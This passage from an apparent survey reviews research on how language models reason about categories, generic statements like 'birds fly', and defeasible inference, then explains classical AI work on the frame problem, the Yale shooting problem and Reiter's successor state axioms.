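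A model's answers alone can't show whether it represents category membership separately from similarity, so the researchers also changed the networks' activations, the lists of numbers each layer produces as a network processes a prompt. Suppose a model should answer no to a question about fruit and puppies, and yes to one about birds and robins. The researchers copied part of the activations from the bird question into the network while it processed the fruit question. If that part encodes that one thing is a kind of another, the model should now answer yes about puppies.

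A training procedure used 3,000 of the questions to find which part to copy. At the best location in each network, the results matched the prediction in 80% to 90% of new cases. Rodriguez and colleagues then looked only at cases where similarity and category disagree, such as penguins and birds, or bees and birds. With the odd-one-out measure, the match fell to between 63% and 67%. This suggests that the same activations carry information about both similarity and category, which the researchers call fundamentally entangled.

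That may be too strong, since the match fell by only three to five points with the text-based measure. The models also make more mistakes on the conflicting cases without any intervention, which would lower the match by itself. Still, the models don't seem to represent a clean category hierarchy separately from similarity.

Researchers also haven't settled whether people infer properties from category membership. Sloman never asked people whether a category's properties extend to things outside it, such as from birds to bats. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that people might use categories to decide whether something inherits a property and similarity to decide how confident to be, which would be close to what the models did.

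### An invented taxonomy

Tests with real animals can't easily separate inference from recall, because nobody knows everything these models had read about those animals. *Latent Taxonomies* (Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues, October 2026) avoided this problem by inventing a taxonomy and controlling every sentence the models saw about it.

Their taxonomy is a tree that splits in two three times, giving eight entities in four pairs. A program generated pronounceable nonsense for all the words, so entities have names such as "bisder" and "ruper", and a property might be "gruffles deakly". Each point where the tree splits has two properties that every entity below it shares, so each entity has six shared properties. It has all six in common with the other member of its pair, four with its next nearest relatives and two with the rest. No sentence names a category or states that a bisder and a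 ruper are alike. A model can infer this only from which entities have the same properties.

The researchers then gave the bisder one extra property, "chubbles bragely", and never told the models whether the ruper had it too. They gave each of the six entities outside that pair its own extra property, such as "chubbles rourly". A model that has learned the categories should assign a higher probability to the ruper chubbling bragely than to it chubbling rourly. This inference passes a property from one member of a category to another, which logic doesn't guarantee, so it is not strictly inheritance. People make the same kind of guess when they hear that robins have sesamoid bones and think that sparrows probably do too, but are much less sure about whales.

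The researchers used models from two open families, Pythia (70 million to 2.8 billion parameters) and OLMo 2 (1 billion or 7 billion). The models' developers had published copies from partway through training, so the researchers could resume training with ordinary text and mix in their own. For 5,000 steps, 4 of the 32 passages in each batch were about the invented entities. Because those passages were short, they made up about 2% to 4% of the text.

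The main measure is the *induction advantage*:

induction advantage = (1/|F|) Σ<sub>f∈F</sub> [ log p(P | f(E)) − (1/|C|) Σ<sub>i</sub> log p(C<sub>i</sub> | f(E)) ]

E is the ruper, P is the bisder's extra property, and the C<sub>i</sub> are the six extra properties from outside the pair. F is a set of 12 sentence patterns, such as "It is known that…", ten of which never appeared in training. For each pattern, the formula takes the logarithm of the probability the model gives P and subtracts the average logarithm for the other six properties, then averages the results over the patterns. If a model gives P a probability of 2% and each of the others 0.5%, the advantage is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.4. An advantage of zero would mean that the categories made no difference.

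As training went on, the models gave the highest probability to facts they had seen, a lower probability to the ruper having the bisder's property, and a clearly lower one still to properties from outside the pair. The gap between the last two disappeared when the researchers left out the shared properties. This is good evidence that the models were using the categories, since everything else about the task stayed the same. So training a network only to predict text can teach it to generalize by category, without anyone telling it what the categories are.

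The categories also appeared in the activations. The researchers took the activations for each of the eight names from a layer in the middle of the network, and a program paired the most similar ones, then paired the pairs. For the OLMo 2 model with 1 billion parameters, this reproduced the invented tree exactly, and for a small Pythia model it came very close. The program always produces an evenly branching tree, so the evidence is in where it placed the names. There are 315 ways to arrange eight names in such a tree, and the program didn't find the right one when it used activations from before the training.

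The models' new knowledge was fragile. When the passages about the invented entities stopped, both the facts and the generalization faded within a few hundred training steps. When the researchers regrouped the same names into new categories, the models gradually lost the old grouping and learned the new one less well than models that had never seen the old one. Given enough examples in the prompt, two models with 1 billion parameters generalized according to the prompt's categories, even though their training supported different ones. This helps a user who wants to correct an outdated classification, but a misleading prompt can also override a correct one.

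Unexpectedly, when all the models were given the same passages, the larger ones tended to have a smaller induction advantage. In the Pythia family, the 70-million-parameter model had the largest advantage, and the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model had a larger one than the 7-billion-parameter version. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that a large network can memorize each fact so quickly that it gains little from learning what the facts have in common. The larger Pythia models did memorize the facts faster, and they were slower to generalize from them. More training on ordinary text before the invented entities were introduced, however, mostly improved generalization.

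The experiment changed the models' size but kept the training data the same, so it does not establish that the leading models of late 2026 are worse at this than small ones. Those models are almost certainly far larger than 7 billion parameters, but their developers also train them on far more text. Sobotka and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may need the facts to appear more often in training. The experiment also measures the probability of a single word and gives the model no chance to reason in writing.

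The finding that prediction alone can produce category-based inference probably carries over to larger models, since it held in two families with different designs and training texts, and the basic training method is the same. The strength of the effect for real categories is much less certain. The models repeatedly saw eight entities in a perfectly regular tree, and when the researchers spaced the facts further apart, the models failed to learn even the facts. Real categories are also messier, and which ones are relevant depends on the property. Rodriguez and colleagues point out that bears and whales are likely to share an artery because both are mammals, but tigers and eagles might share a way of hunting.

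### Where models lack knowledge of categories

A model can only use a category it knows something about. Sun, Xin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models a Good Replacement of Taxonomies?*, tested 18 models on ten taxonomies, including shopping categories, diseases, languages and living things. They asked whether one category was a type of another, and the models could answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". In the harder version, the wrong parent category was always closely related to the right one.

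The November 2023 version of GPT-4 got 92% of these questions right for eBay's product categories and 86% for Google's. It got 65% right for a biological taxonomy of more than two million entries and 63% for a taxonomy of the world's languages. These last two scores are low, since answering yes or no at random would score 50%. But the test doesn't count "I don't know" as correct, which makes careful models look worse. On the languages, Claude 3 Opus got only 24% right because it said "I don't know" 71% of the time. It gave a wrong answer to 4% of the questions, compared with 22% for GPT-4.

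In most of the taxonomies, the models did worse toward the leaves, where the categories are narrowest. GPT-4 could place Sinitic languages within the Sino-Tibetan family, but it made a mistake about whether Hailu is a type of Hakka Chinese. Biology seemed to be an exception. Scores rose again at the last step, from species to genus, probably because a species' name includes its genus, as *Verbascum chaixii* includes *Verbascum*. At the middle levels, where the names contain no such clue, even the best models were only slightly better than guessing.

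Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step didn't raise its scores, which makes sense if it was missing the facts. Training on the taxonomies helped much more. Sun and colleagues found that a model with only 3 billion parameters beat GPT-4 on the languages after this training, getting 71% correct. Few of these facts are common sense, though. Hardly anyone knows what Hailu is, and the models did well on the categories that shoppers use.

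Missing knowledge about categories can also affect what a model recognizes in a picture. In *The LLM Bottleneck*, Tan, Qing and Gong (2025) used four-option questions to ask models to classify the same image at several levels, for example as an anemone fish, a fish and a vertebrate. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model, identified the species in 55% of the plant pictures but got every level right in only 33%. GPT-4o did a little better, with 63% and 36%.

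To find the cause, the researchers replaced each picture with the name of the species and asked the same questions. The language model inside a smaller Qwen model, with 7 billion parameters, got all the levels right for only 64% of bird species. This standard is strict because, although the name reveals the species, the model must still get the other three levels right. A model that was right 86% of the time at each of those levels would score about the same if its mistakes were independent. Still, a system that can't classify a blue jay correctly from its name is unlikely to do so from a photograph.

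GPT-4o got 99% of the bird species right in text, so its trouble with pictures must have another cause. Its worst result in text was on manufactured objects, where it got every level of the hierarchy right only 42% of the time. It may know less about furniture and tools than about birds, but these objects also fit less neatly into a hierarchy, so there may be more than one reasonable answer.

The smaller Qwen model apparently had more of the knowledge than its answers showed. Tan and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the categories from its activations, and these were almost always right. However, the classifiers were trained on the correct answers, so some of that knowledge may have come from their training rather than from the model.

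A model may also apply a category in one language and fail to apply it in another. In *Towards Robust Knowledge Representations in Multilingual LLMs*, Arora, Jain and colleagues (2024) chose 35 general concepts and 2,396 well-known examples of them. They asked each model whether a concept had a certain property, then whether an example of that concept had it, and counted how often the two answers contradicted each other. Claude 3 Sonnet contradicted itself in 0.13% of cases in English, 1.9% in German, 7.3% in Spanish and 14.7% in Hindi. Claude Instant, an older and weaker model, did so in 3.4% of cases in English and 36.5% in Hindi.

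A program that moved up a stored hierarchy of categories would give consistent answers in any language, as long as someone had translated the words. Arora and colleagues think that the models do worse in Hindi because their training data contained less of it. Some of the contradictions may simply come from translation errors, since the researchers used software to translate the questions and a mistranslated question can make two sensible answers conflict.

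## Rules with exceptions

Few everyday rules about categories hold for every member. Adults have jobs, for example, but many adult students don't. Linguists call a sentence like "birds fly" a generic. It generalizes without a word such as "all" or "most" and stays true despite exceptions.

"Birds fly" can't mean that all birds fly, because then a single penguin would make it false. "Most birds fly" is a better reading, but "most" doesn't work for other generics. Most Canadians are right-handed, yet "Canadians are right-handed" sounds false. "Ducks lay eggs" sounds true, although drakes and ducklings don't lay eggs. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, add "pit bulls attack children", which can sound true even though very few pit bulls do.

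So counting the members of a category that fit a generic doesn't settle whether the generic is true, and linguists have struggled to say what does. As a rough guide, Kirkpatrick and Sterken paraphrase "a lion has a tail" as "if x is a lion then, typically, x has a tail". Read the same way, "birds fly" is enough for someone who knows only that Tweety is a bird to reasonably conclude that Tweety flies.

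### Drawing a conclusion and taking it back

Deductive logic has a property called monotonicity, which means that adding premises never removes a conclusion. If Γ and Δ are sets of sentences and φ is a sentence, then

if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ∪ Δ ⊢ φ

where ⊢ means "is enough to prove". If all birds fly and Tweety is a bird, then Tweety flies, whatever else we learn. Finding out that Tweety can't fly would only show that one of the premises was false.

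The generic statement "Birds fly" and the premise "Tweety is a bird" support the conclusion that Tweety flies. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins don't fly, we should drop the conclusion, even though both original premises are still true. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* defines it as rationally compelling but not deductively valid.

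Monotonicity is convenient for programmers because a program can store whatever it has proved and never check it again. A program that reasons by default has to be ready to withdraw a conclusion and anything it has derived from it. For example, if it learns that Tweety can't fly, it must also withdraw the conclusion that Tweety needs a cage with a lid.

In 1980 the computer scientist Raymond Reiter proposed a standard form for rules of this kind. Each one has a premise, a consistency check and a conclusion:

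bird(x) : flies(x) / flies(x)

This means that if x is a bird, and nothing else the program accepts contradicts x flying, then the program may conclude that x flies. The check makes the reasoning non-monotonic, because a new fact can cause the check to fail. It also requires a lot of computation. To apply one rule, a program has to establish that no contradiction follows from everything else it accepts, and in a logic as expressive as Cyc's, no procedure can always determine whether one does.

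Suppose Tweety is a penguin. If the program has "no penguin flies" as a rule without exceptions, the consistency check fails and the rule that birds fly doesn't apply. But "penguins don't fly" is usually a default too. Either default can then be applied first and block the other, so Reiter's form alone allows one set of conclusions in which Tweety flies and another in which he doesn't.

Most people would choose the second without hesitating. All penguins are birds, so anyone who states a rule about penguins has presumably taken the rule about birds into account. Logicians therefore add a preference for the rule about the more specific category, which Kirkpatrick and Sterken call the penguin principle. A programmer can implement this preference by ranking the two rules, or by adding "x is not a penguin" to the consistency check in the rule about birds. The second method requires changing that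 rule again for ostriches, kiwis and every other exception.

Preferring the more specific rule doesn't always resolve a conflict. Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican. Suppose that Quakers are usually pacifists and Republicans usually are not. Neither category contains the other, so neither rule takes priority, and a cautious reasoner concludes nothing about whether Nixon was a pacifist. Logicians call this the Nixon diamond, after the shape of its diagram. A cautious reasoner can still draw some conclusions. If Quakers are doves, Republicans are hawks, and both doves and hawks are politically active, then Nixon was probably politically active whichever side he took.

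In Reiter's logic, an exception to a rule never makes the rule less reliable for anything else. Suppose heavy blocks are normally on the table, blocks A and B are both heavy, and A is not on the table. The rule fails for A, but nothing contradicts B being on the table, so we can conclude that it is. A person might hesitate, since whoever moved A may have moved B too.

### Testing 28 models on 20 patterns

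Kirkpatrick and Sterken turned these and similar cases, 20 patterns in all, into yes-or-no questions for 28 language models from 2023 and 2024. They wrote one question for each pattern by hand and produced 19 more with help from Claude 2, checking each one. A typical question asks whether, from "Dogs have a tail" and "David is a dog", we can defeasibly infer "David has a tail". A matching set used invented kinds, such as zarpies, which live in the ocean.

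The models answered under three conditions: with the question alone (zero-shot), after four worked examples (few-shot), and with chain-of-thought prompting. The main scores cover 15 patterns whose answers are uncontroversial among experts. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Question alone | Change with examples | Change with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 96.5% | −6.8 | −7.6 |
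| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.0% | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 93.5% | +2.0 | −12.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 87.9% | −4.0 | −18.8 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 78.2% | +16.3 | +17.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 78.1% | −1.0 | −41.5 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 50.8% | +25.1 | +5.5 |
| Code Llama 34B | 6.5% | +13.8 | +62.8 |

The best models did very well on the question alone, and larger models didn't always do better. Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, scored 92.7%, while the 27-billion-parameter version scored 86.4%. Ten of the 28 models scored near or below 50%. The models' rates of answering "yes" to questions about real kinds correlated closely with their rates for the invented versions, at 0.95 on average. The models were apparently responding more to the form of the argument than to facts about real kinds, such as dogs.

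Chain-of-thought prompting unexpectedly lowered accuracy by an average of 11.14 points among the 18 models that scored above 75% on the question alone. The effect varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15.74 points, and four models improved. Yi Chat 34B and two Llama 2 models account for more than half of the net loss, and without them the average drop is 5.6 points.

Selecting models for their high starting scores also makes their scores more likely to fall than rise. The ten weaker models gained 9.2 points on average from writing out their reasoning, though two Code Llama models account for most of that gain.

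Kirkpatrick and Sterken read wrong answers from three models to find out what went wrong. One question had three premises: hummingbirds drink nectar, a hummingbird named Frank doesn't, and Henry is a quick hummingbird. The task was to say whether we can defeasibly infer that Henry drinks nectar. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote that Henry probably does and that his being quick is irrelevant, but it answered "no" because the inference could turn out to be false. Its everyday reasoning was correct, but it misapplied the word "defeasibly", which allows for an inference that might turn out false.

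### Whether models take "birds" to mean "all birds"

Kirkpatrick and Sterken also asked whether some of the same conclusions follow *deductively*, first from the generic and then from a version with "all". The simplest pattern shows the result most clearly. These are averages over the 28 models:

| Premises | Question | Right answer | Models answering "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs have a tail; David is a dog | Can we defeasibly infer that David has a tail? | Yes | 80.5% |
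| Dogs have a tail; David is a dog | Does it deductively follow? | No | 74.9% |
| All dogs have a tail; David is a dog | Does it deductively follow? | Yes | 74.8% |

The models usually accepted the default inference, but only 25.1% of their answers correctly said it was not a deduction. Adding "all" made no difference. Kirkpatrick and Sterken conclude that most models either can't tell defeasible from deductive reasoning or treat generics as universal statements.

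A habit of answering "yes" would produce much the same figures. Part of the argument is that the more often a model accepted the default inference in this pattern, the less often it denied the deduction (a correlation of −0.68). But a model that always says "yes" gets every question of the first kind right and every question of the second kind wrong, so the habit alone would create that correlation. In one pattern, the premises state that Tweety doesn't fly, so "no" is the right answer to both questions. The correlation there is 0.90, and the habit would produce a positive correlation in that case too.

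Kirkpatrick and Sterken accept that some models may have been defaulting to "yes". This habit could also have inflated the main scores, because "yes" is the right answer for 12 of the 15 patterns. A model that always answered "yes" would score about 80%. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 80.1%, and Llama 2 13B scored 79.9%, so their results may not reflect any reasoning. Llama 2 13B then lost 41 points when it had to write out its reasoning, which may be because it stopped defaulting to "yes" rather than because its ability got worse. Most of the worked examples in the few-shot condition also had the answer "yes", which may be part of why they helped weaker models.

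The habit can't be the whole explanation, though. When the premises stated that Tweety doesn't fly, 87% of answers correctly rejected the conclusion that he does.

Some of the low scores on the "all" questions come from premises that contradict each other. In one pattern, David and Chuck are dogs, Chuck has no tail, and the rule becomes "all dogs have a tail". In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so "yes, David has a tail" counts as correct, but the models gave that answer only 30% of the time. In the Tweety pattern, the premises are that all birds fly, Tweety is a bird and Tweety doesn't fly. The "correct" answer is that Tweety flies, and the models scored 7%. Refusing to draw conclusions from premises like these is sensible, and it doesn't show that a model has misunderstood "all".

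Four of the eight patterns in this comparison have no such conflicts. On those four, the models correctly denied the deduction in 25% to 34% of cases.

The answer key for default inferences is also open to dispute, because it follows the judgments of experts on non-monotonic logic, and ordinary people don't always agree with them. Kirkpatrick and Sterken cite experiments by Renée Elio and Francis Jeffry Pelletier in which people often resisted a default conclusion about something that was already an exception to another rule. For instance, the experts would infer that Fido, a three-legged dog, is hairy, because having three legs has nothing to do with hair, but ordinary people may suspect that a dog that is odd in one way is odd in others.

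In another question, the premises are that adults have driving licenses and that Mary doesn't have one. The model must decide whether we can defeasibly infer that she isn't an adult. GPT-4 answered yes, which counts as correct, and Mixtral 8x7B answered no. Many readers would agree with Mixtral. No human participants took the test, so we don't know how people would score.

Most people also don't use the phrase "defeasibly infer". When Kirkpatrick and Sterken used "defeasibly conclude" in the final question instead, the models' results correlated almost perfectly with the original ones (0.99). When they put everything into a single "if" sentence and asked whether the conclusion was reasonable, there was almost no correlation (−0.05).

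These models seem to have rarely distinguished what probably follows from what must follow, at least when the question used technical terms. The evidence that they took "birds fly" to mean that every bird flies is much weaker, and an earlier test of seven models counts against that claim. In *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024) found that the models responded to exceptions such as "penguins don't fly" much as people do, though not consistently.

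### Weighing new evidence

New information can also make a conclusion more or less likely without settling it. Allaway and McKeown (2025), in *Evaluating Defeasible Reasoning in LLMs with DEFREASING*, tested this with about 95,000 automatically generated questions. In one set, cats sleep in trees and a wumox is a cat, so wumoxes presumably sleep in trees. The model then gets one more piece of information and has to decide whether it makes the conclusion more likely, makes it less likely or has no impact:

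- Leopards are cats, and they sleep in trees (more likely).
- Koalas are not cats, but they sleep in trees (more likely).
- Cheetahs are cats, but they don't sleep in trees (less likely).
- Dogs are not cats, and they don't sleep in trees (no impact).
- Cats sleep in beds (no impact).

None of the 12 models did well on all five patterns. Llama 3 had the best overall result, an F1 score of about 0.64. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes a model both for missing an answer and for overusing it. Llama 3 was right more than 93% of the time when the information mattered, but almost never when it was irrelevant. GPT-4, by contrast, recognized nearly all of the irrelevant information, but when told that another kind of cat slept in trees, it answered "more likely" in only 1% of the simplest cases.

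People disagree with GPT-4's answer, although it is defensible as logic. Someone who already accepts that cats sleep in trees learns little from hearing that leopards do. Allaway and McKeown had people answer 390 of the questions, and those answers matched the key 79% of the time. Most of the disagreement was about the koala questions and some of the exceptions, such as whether moose that have lost their teeth count as evidence about moose. On everything else, including the leopard questions, people matched the key 96% of the time.

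Some newer models show the same pattern as GPT-4. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tested open models in 12 configurations on half of one subset of these questions, and overall accuracy ranged from 70% to 83%. Those figures aren't comparable with the F1 of 0.64, because the measure and the mix of questions were both different. Qwen3.5-4B, which took the whole subset, got 99.7% of the exceptions right but only 5.4% of the questions like the one about leopards.

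The same 12 configurations did well when a test stated its default rules explicitly. Ten scored above 91% on one such test, LogicNMR. But on Belief-R, where new evidence sometimes requires dropping an earlier conclusion, 11 of the 12 did so less than 6% of the time. The comparison did not include the leading closed models.

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, looked more closely at this tendency not to revise. They gave models default rules about things with made-up names, then added new facts one at a time. After each fact, they asked whether a conclusion still held and whether the fact had strengthened or weakened it. GPT-5.1 answered correctly 97% of the time when a new fact supported its existing belief, but only 3.5% of the time when the fact should have overturned it.

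GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, correctly labelled 95% of the facts of that second kind as weakening the conclusion, but it judged the conclusion itself correctly only 20% of the time. It seems to have identified the effect of the evidence without using it to judge the conclusion, much like ChatGPT with Romeo's suicide.

Reasoning in writing greatly reduced the gap in accuracy between welcome and unwelcome evidence in at least one model, Qwen3-32B, from 67 points with its thinking mode off to 1 point with it on. But GPT-5-mini also reasons before it answers, and its gap was 67 points. GPT-5-mini had no gap on questions about inheriting properties through a taxonomy, so it can revise its answers on some kinds of questions. Sadhu and colleagues call the gap confirmation bias, after the human tendency, but they didn't test people on the same conversations.

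Longer reasoning now seems to have quite a different effect than it did in the models of 2023 and 2024. Deveci and colleagues found that it usually helps on their own test, which has 12 kinds of task with rules, exceptions and priorities written in symbols. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a Google model, completed 61.5% of the tasks at its lowest reasoning setting and 82.4% at its highest.

Even Gemini's accuracy depended heavily on how the rules settled conflicts. One task was to work out which claims still hold when arguments conflict. Gemini got 97% of these problems right when the winner depended on the last default rule in each argument, but only 27% when it depended on the weakest step anywhere in each argument.

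Training on these puzzles doesn't seem to improve performance on everyday generics. Deveci and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on similar problems, which raised its score on new ones from 20% to 53%, but its accuracy on the questions about cats and leopards stayed at 70%.

### How far an exception should reach

A reasoner that finds an exception to a rule also has to decide how broadly the exception applies. *DeFAb* (Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez, 2026) illustrates this with a penguin that doesn't fly. The useful exception to the rule that birds fly covers all penguins. If it covered only that penguin, the reasoner would make the same mistake about the next one, and if it covered all birds, the reasoner would lose good predictions about robins.

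Cooper and colleagues' test uses facts about genes and proteins. A model has to supply a missing fact or rule, or add an exception that cancels one wrong prediction without changing the others. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, OpenAI models from July and September 2026, solved all 336 tasks with both prompt styles. Four other models failed 1,054 times in total, but in 1,018 of those cases the answer was in the wrong format or ran out of space. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 133 tasks with one prompt style and all 336 with the other.

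These results show that the strongest models can edit a set of default rules without breaking it. They don't show that the models can choose the right scope for an exception, because exempting only the single case in question was enough to pass, and a simple program also solved every task. Cooper and colleagues have designed a harder version in which the exception must also cover related cases and no others, but it was still under development in late October 2026.

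## The logic of actions and their effects

Some facts, such as a bird being a penguin, are permanent, while others, such as a cup being full of tea, change when someone acts. A program that reasons about everyday events has to work out which facts an action makes true, which it makes false and which it leaves unchanged. The last of these turned out to be surprisingly hard.

### Situations, actions and fluents

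In 1969 McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced the situation calculus, a notation for reasoning about actions and their effects. As Davis (2017) describes it in *Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning*, a situation is the world at one moment, and an action leads from one situation to the next. A fluent is anything that can differ between situations, such as whether a cup is full.

Suppose an empty cup stands on a kitchen counter with a spoon in it. Call this situation S₀. Filling the cup leads to a new situation, result(fill, S₀). Carrying it to the table after that leads to result(carry, result(fill, S₀)), which reads from the inside outward. A programmer describes what the actions do with effect axioms:

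Full(result(fill, s))

OnTable(result(carry, s))

In any situation, the cup is full after someone fills it and on the table after someone carries it there. The program must perform state tracking, which means working out which fluents hold after a sequence of actions.

### The frame problem

Suppose someone fills the cup and then carries it to the table. Anyone would expect the cup to still be full, but the program can prove only that it is on the table, because neither axiom rules out that carrying a cup empties it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives a similar example, in which someone paints a red object blue and then moves it into the garden. The effect axioms establish that the object is in the garden, but not that it is still blue.

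The obvious repair is to add an axiom that carrying leaves a full cup full:

Full(s) ⇒ Full(result(carry, s))

A frame axiom states that a particular action leaves a particular fluent unchanged. One is easy to write, but even a small kitchen with 10 actions and 20 fluents requires many. It has 10 × 20 = 200 combinations of an action and a fluent. If each action changes two fluents, 20 of those combinations are changes, and each of the other 180 needs its own frame axiom. With 100 actions and 1,000 fluents, the same calculation gives 99,800 frame axioms.

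Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Actions*, roughly double the count because a fluent can stay false as well as stay true. For instance, an empty cup is still empty after someone carries it. Their list of things that don't affect an object's color includes using the phone and electing a new prime minister of Canada.

The frame problem is how to represent what actions leave unchanged without writing a separate rule for each action and each fact it doesn't affect. Lespérance's *Reasoning about Action and the Frame Problem* divides it into stating briefly what stays the same and computing it quickly. A short list of axioms doesn't guarantee a fast program. Davis points out that when a program tries to prove what is true after several actions, a huge share of the proof may consist of carrying unchanged facts forward one step at a time.

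A program that knows everything about its small world can avoid the problem. In STRIPS, the program keeps a list of every true fluent, and each action specifies which facts to add and which to delete. Carrying the cup deletes "on the counter", adds "on the table", and leaves the rest of the list unchanged. Lespérance notes that this fails when the program's information is incomplete. A fact that isn't on the list counts as false, so the list can't record that the milk is either in the fridge or on the doorstep.

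All of this assumes that most things stay the same when someone acts, which the philosopher Jerry Fodor questioned. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on, so switching the fridge off changes a fact about every particle in the universe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that one short logical formula can describe this change, so fridgeons don't cause programmers a practical problem. But they do show that assuming persistence is reasonable only when the fluents are well chosen.

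### Assuming that facts persist

McCarthy's remedy was to make persistence a default, like the rule that birds fly. He called it the common-sense law of inertia, and in a slightly simplified form it is

Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, a, s) ⇒ Holds(f, result(a, s))

If a fluent f holds in situation s, and action a is not abnormal with respect to f, then f still holds after the action. The programmer states the known abnormalities, for example that drinking the tea is abnormal with respect to the cup being full. The program then assumes that there are no more abnormalities than the axioms require. The idea, as McCarthy put it in his lecture notes *What is common sense?* (1988), is that objects change their locations and colors only for a reason.

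Here, "no more than the axioms require" means that we consider every possible story that fits the axioms and discard a story if another has only some of its abnormalities. The program may conclude whatever is true in all the remaining stories.

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tried this on a very short story, which became known as the Yale shooting problem after their university. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person. Their axioms amount to this:

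- The person is alive at the start.
- After someone loads the gun, it is loaded.
- If someone shoots while the gun is loaded, the person is dead afterwards, and the shot is abnormal with respect to the person being alive.
- Facts persist unless something is abnormal.

No axiom gives waiting any effect, so the person should end up dead. But two stories survive:

| Situation | Expected story | Unwanted story |
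|---|---|---|
| S₀, at the start | alive | alive |
| S₁, after loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| S₂, after waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| S₃, after shooting | dead | alive |
| The one abnormality | the person stops being alive at the shot | the gun stops being loaded during the wait |

A reasoner gets the expected story by starting at the beginning and assuming that everything is normal for as long as possible. The person stays alive and the gun stays loaded through the wait. The shot then kills the person, which is one abnormality.

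The other story comes from reasoning backward from the end. If the shot is not abnormal with respect to the person being alive, the person survives. By the third axiom, the gun then can't have been loaded in S₂. It was loaded in S₁, so it must have become unloaded during the wait, which also counts as one abnormality.

Every story contains some abnormality, and neither story's abnormalities include all of the other's, so the program can't discard either story. It can conclude that the person is alive until the shot, but not whether the person is alive afterwards. This happens because the program counts an unexplained change the same as an explained one. Similarly, if someone fills the cup with tea, waits, and tips it over a book, the same reasoning allows the tea to vanish during the wait and the book to stay dry.

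Hanks and McDermott got the same result with Reiter's default logic and with a third logic that McDermott had helped to design. This surprised them because the familiar conflicts between defaults, such as the Nixon example, involve two rules that support opposite conclusions. The shooting story has only one default rule, and applying it at one moment prevents the program from applying it at another.

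One possible fix, from Yoav Shoham, is to prefer stories in which abnormalities happen as late as possible. This keeps the gun loaded until the shot. But if several years passed before the shot, it would be reasonable to suspect that the gun was no longer loaded. The preference also gives odd explanations. If someone leaves a full cup of tea on the table in the morning and finds it empty in the evening, the preference implies that the tea disappeared just before they looked.

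Hanks and McDermott objected, more basically, that a logician can write the preference for late abnormalities into a more complicated logic, as Vladimir Lifschitz did, only after deciding on other grounds which conclusions are right. Researchers had hoped that a simple, general method of assuming as little abnormality as possible would produce those conclusions by itself. McCarthy conceded in 1990 that the more elaborate treatments were still not entirely satisfactory.

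### Listing everything that can change a fluent

Raymond Reiter's solution goes through the fluents one at a time. For each fluent, the programmer collects all the effect axioms that mention it and assumes that they cover every way the fluent can change. If filling is the only listed way for the cup to become full, and the cup was empty before an action and full after it, then the action was filling. Brachman and Levesque show that these assumptions combine into a single formula, the successor state axiom. For a fluent F,

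F(result(a, s)) ⇔ P(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬N(a, s))

P stands for the conditions under which action a makes F true, and N for the conditions under which it makes F false. A fluent holds after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it held before and the action did not make it false.

In the kitchen, filling the cup makes it full, while drinking the tea or dropping the cup makes it not full:

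Full(result(a, s)) ⇔ a = fill ∨ (Full(s) ∧ a ≠ drink ∧ a ≠ drop)

The program can now track the tea. After someone fills the cup, it is full because the action was filling. When someone then carries it to the table, it stays full because it was full before and carrying is neither drinking nor dropping. The program can infer this without any axiom that mentions carrying.

The kitchen with 20 fluents now needs 20 of these axioms, which replace both the 20 effect axioms and the 180 frame axioms. Each axiom is fairly short because it includes only the actions that affect its fluent, an average of one in this kitchen. The program also needs one axiom for each action's preconditions and a statement that actions with different names are different actions.

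Loading is the only action in the story that affects whether the gun is loaded, so the axiom for Loaded is Loaded(result(a, s)) ⇔ a = load ∨ Loaded(s). Ordinary deduction now shows that the gun is still loaded after the wait.

A default assumption remains, but the programmer now makes it in advance. If the programmer forgets that the dog can knock the cup over, the program will deduce that the tea is still there. This is fairly easy to fix, because the successor state axioms can be generated automatically from a list of effects. The programmer only has to add what the dog changes and generate the axioms again. But simply adding a fact about the dog can't make the program withdraw its conclusion, because deduction from a fixed set of axioms is monotonic.

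Reiter's solution also requires every action to have a definite effect, so it doesn't cover actions such as dropping a cup, which may or may not break. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical frame problem as "more-or-less solved". Lespérance agrees that the problem of stating what persists is solved for actions with definite effects, but says that computing it quickly is solved only in restricted cases and is probably unsolvable in general. According to Davis, people still have to write frame axioms by hand when a theory's causal rules don't have a standard form.

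### Indirect effects

When someone carries a cup of tea with a spoon in it from the counter to the table, the tea and the spoon move too. Such an indirect effect of an action is called a ramification.

Reiter's method makes it easy to miss an action's indirect effects. If the programmer lists only the direct effects of carrying the cup, the assumption that the list is complete implies that the spoon in the cup is still at the counter. The programmer could add a condition to the axiom for the spoon's location, saying that carrying the cup moves the spoon if the spoon is in it. But similar additions would be needed for a tea bag, a fly and anything else that might be in a cup, and for a cup on a tray that someone lifts.

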